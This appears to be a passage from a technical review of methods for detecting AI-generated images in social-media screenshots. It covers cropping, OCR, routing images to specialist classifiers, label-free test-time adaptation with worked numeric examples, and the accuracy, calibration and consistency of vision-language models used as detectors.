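Cropping screenshots to the picture raised recall by an average of 5 points for the ten image detectors and lowered it by 12.8 points for eight general vision-language models. The vision-language models can read the surrounding text, which sometimes reveals the answer, as when one post disclosed that its image was AI-enhanced. A user should therefore crop for an image detector but give a vision-language model the full screenshot, unless the aim is to test whether it can judge the picture alone.

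The study had no cropped versions of its real photographs, so the effect of cropping on false positives is unknown. Cropping could well increase false positives for some detectors, because AIDE's extra detections might be partly due to a general tendency to give cropped pictures higher scores.

OCR software can read the text in a screenshot at full size before the classifier shrinks the image, and a second model can then use the words. The detector in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) takes the image, the post's own text and the OCR text as separate inputs. This should help most with hateful memes and posts whose meaning depends on the wording. But OCR mistakes then lead to classification mistakes, as they did for the meme classifiers that Kirk and colleagues tested.

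#### Sending screenshots to a different model

A user could also sort the images first and send the screenshots to a classifier trained for them. Suppose a general classifier is right on 90% of ordinary images and 60% of screenshots, while the specialist is right on 70% and 80%. If Gemini-3.1-flash-lite sorts the 35,870 climate images, it sends the specialist 2,171 of the 2,467 screenshots, plus 887 other images by mistake.

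Accuracy on screenshots rises from 60% to 78%. Overall accuracy rises only from 87.9% to 88.7%, partly because screenshots are rare in this collection and the specialist does worse on images sent to it by mistake. The overall gain would be much larger in a collection made up mostly of screenshots, but the user could then simply run the specialist on every image.

### Adaptation without labels

Test-time adaptation changes a classifier while it is in use, based only on the unlabelled images it receives. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) describes two common methods. One recomputes the averages and spreads the network uses to standardize its features. The other adjusts a few of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident.

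An example with one feature shows when the first method works. Suppose the feature averages 3 for generated images and 1 for real ones, and half the source images are generated. The network subtracts the overall average of 2, so the class averages become +1 and −1, with the decision boundary at 0. Now suppose compression lowers the feature by 1 for every image.

| Target collection | Average subtracted | Generated images | Real images |
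|---|---|---|---|
| Half generated, no adaptation | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Half generated, new average | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10% generated, new average | 0.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

The new average corrects the problem if the class proportions are unchanged. If only a tenth of the images are generated, the new average moves the real images almost onto the boundary, and normal variation would push many of them across it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that shifts in practice often change the images and the class proportions together.

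Making predictions more confident helps when most of them are already right. For the detector that relies only on format, greater confidence would push its mistakes further from the decision boundary. Mistakes can also accumulate when adaptation continues over many images, because each change to the network affects the predictions that guide the next change.

Yang and colleagues also tried a label-free version of their threshold method. It often did nearly as well as the version with labels, reaching 97.6% for RINE on GenImage, but it sometimes made detectors much worse. The accuracy of CNNSpot, an older detector, on images from BigGAN fell from 50%, the level of random guessing, to 38%.

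The simplest label-free version sets the threshold at the average score. Suppose real images score −2 on average and generated ones 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 7.4% of the collection is generated. The average score is then −1.7, and a threshold there flags 38% of the real images, compared with 2.3% at the original threshold of 0.

Adaptation doesn't always harm accuracy when only the class proportions change. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tested its adaptation method, TALOR, on image streams with this kind of change, and accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point even when the most common class was 100 times as common as the rarest. Those tests used the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, though, and a two-class collection with few positive examples may be harder.

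*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) cites several studies in which adaptation failed under complex shifts. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) describes adaptation as unstable under long or severe shifts and proposes occasionally requesting a label. For a fixed collection of screenshots, it is simpler to label a random sample and use it to compare the adapted classifier with the original. A user needs this comparison to tell whether adaptation has helped.

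### Vision-language models as replacements

General vision-language models need no source dataset for the task, so they can't pick up shortcuts from one. They did clearly better than the other types of detector in the October 2026 tests by Yu and colleagues.

| Type | Models | Mean recall | Mean false positive rate | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General vision-language models | 8 | 52% | 6% | 73% |
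| Multimodal models specialised in detecting fakes | 6 | 39% | 18% | 60% |
| Image detectors | 10 | 28% | 12% | 58% |

The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, detected 60% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the real photographs as fake, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. These figures are for cropped pictures wherever the original file was a post or collage.

Part of the advantage comes from knowledge of events. When Yu and colleagues showed the models a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi-K3 pointed out that the sign had survived the wildfire and that the letters and flames looked odd. GPT-5.6-sol judged the picture real because the light and terrain looked right. Some models also recognised fakes that had circulated before. Such knowledge helps with old rumours, but a model can't rely on it for events after its training.

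Vision-language models do much better on easier images. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 198 clean face portraits, a third of them real and the rest made by two generators in July 2025. GPT-5.6-sol had a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. The same model scored 69% on the images Yu and colleagues collected. On Deshmukh and colleagues' difficult images, the AUC of seven such models ranged from 0.47 to 0.79. A high score on clean portraits therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on screenshots, just as a high score on GenImage didn't for the older detectors.

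These models can also have badly placed thresholds. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 AI-generated portraits but also flagged 23% of the real ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. Kim and colleagues measured how well models told the classes apart separately from how much they favoured one answer, and Claude Fable 5 told the classes apart better than GPT-5.6-sol. Under the usual bell-curve model, it would have been about 96% accurate if it had the same ability but favoured neither answer.

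This is harder to correct than in an ordinary classifier, because a yes-or-no answer has no threshold to adjust. Kim and colleagues also asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, but the ratings did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, although the July models improved on the June ones. A user could test different wordings of the question on labelled screenshots and keep the one with the best balance of errors.

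Answers can also change from one run to the next. Kim and colleagues ran each test six times, giving the models a different set of four labelled examples each time. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on 26% of the portraits, compared with 11% for Claude Fable 5 and 37% for GPT-5.6-terra. Some of this variation was random and also appeared when the prompt stayed the same. Anyone who uses such a model on a collection should therefore settle on the model version, wording and examples before measuring its accuracy, and measure again after changing any of them.
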